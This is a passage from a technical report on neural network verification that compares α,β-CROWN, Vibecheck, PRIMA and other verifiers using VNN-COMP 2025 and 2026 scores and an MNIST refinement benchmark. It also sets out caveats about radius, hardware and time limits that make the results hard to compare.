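*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives scores for 16 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for 24. The table shows the main results for six of the verifiers.

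| Verifier | Score 2025, of 1,600 | Score 2026, of 2,400 | Proofs 2026 | Counterexamples 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The organisers concluded in both years that the best verifiers combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, shows how much branch and bound adds. It looks for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran on a CPU.

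The leading verifiers still use solvers. α,β-CROWN uses MILPs with tight α-CROWN bounds on smaller networks and adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude points no real input produces. Vibecheck combines slope optimisation, MILPs and branch and bound on a GPU, and came within 3% of the winner's score.

DeepSRGR, ARENA and Hybrid MILP did not take part, so the scores do not rank refinement methods directly. Short time limits also favour fast methods. In 2026, the 200 CIFAR-100 problems had a combined limit of 5.6 hours, or about 100 seconds each. Liao and colleagues argue that developers have adapted their verifiers to such problems and neglected harder ones.

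The 2026 competition included a benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen aimed at this gap. He had trained six image classifiers for provable robustness and run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It left 2,994 problems undecided, and on one of the CIFAR-10 networks it left 14.3% undecided. So branch and bound can run out of time even on networks trained for verification.

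### Gain and cost on one network

Most of the methods have results for an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons at a radius of about 0.026. The table shows each method's gain over DeepPoly in percentage points. The last column gives the average number of seconds per image that each method adds to DeepPoly's runtime, which is a fraction of a second.

| Method | ε | Images | DeepPoly | With the method | Gain | Added time |
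|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineZono | 0.026 | 1,000 | 16% | 31% | 15 | 310 s |
| OptC2V | 0.026 | 1,000 | 16% | 43% | 27 | 137 s |
| kPoly | 0.026 | 1,000 | 16% | 44% | 28 | 307 s |
| PRIMA | 0.026 | 1,000 | 16% | 51% | 35 | 159 s |
| DeepSRGR | 0.026 | 50 | 38% | 62% | 24 | 1,689 s |
| ARENA | 0.025 | 100 | about 23% | 45% | about 22 | 650 s |
| α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | 0.026 | 100 | about 16% | 33% | about 17 | 7 s |
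| α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | 0.026 | 100 | about 16% | 40% | about 24 | 1,026 s |
| Refined α,β-CROWN | 0.026 | 100 | about 16% | 77% | about 61 | 92 s |
| Hybrid MILP | 0.026 | 100 | about 16% | 77% | about 61 | 46 s |

Some of the baselines are estimates. ARENA's is its total of 45 images minus the 22 that its refinement verified. The last four rows use DeepPoly's result on the first 1,000 images, because Liao and colleagues did not run DeepPoly on their 100.

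Even rows for nominally the same network are not strictly comparable. Yang and colleagues trained their own network for DeepSRGR, so its weights differ, and DeepPoly verified more than twice as large a share of images on it as on the other network. DeepSRGR's 62% therefore looks better than it would there. The sets of images also differ, and in a set of 50, each image counts for two percentage points.

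Small changes in the radius also affect the results. In the 2019 experiments, RefineZono proved 67% of the correctly classified images robust on this network at a radius of 0.02, compared with 31% of all images at 0.026. ARENA's slightly smaller radius therefore gives it a small advantage over the results in the rows at 0.026.

The times are the least comparable column. DeepSRGR solved its LPs in parallel on a server, while Hybrid MILP used a GPU followed by 20 CPU threads, and the processors span several years. The limits also differ, since RefineZono limits the time for each neuron's program, DeepSRGR limits the number of rounds, and α,β-CROWN limits the total time per image. α,β-CROWN's average of 1,026 seconds under a 2,000-second limit mostly reflects the images it failed to decide, so a higher limit would raise the average without necessarily verifying more images.
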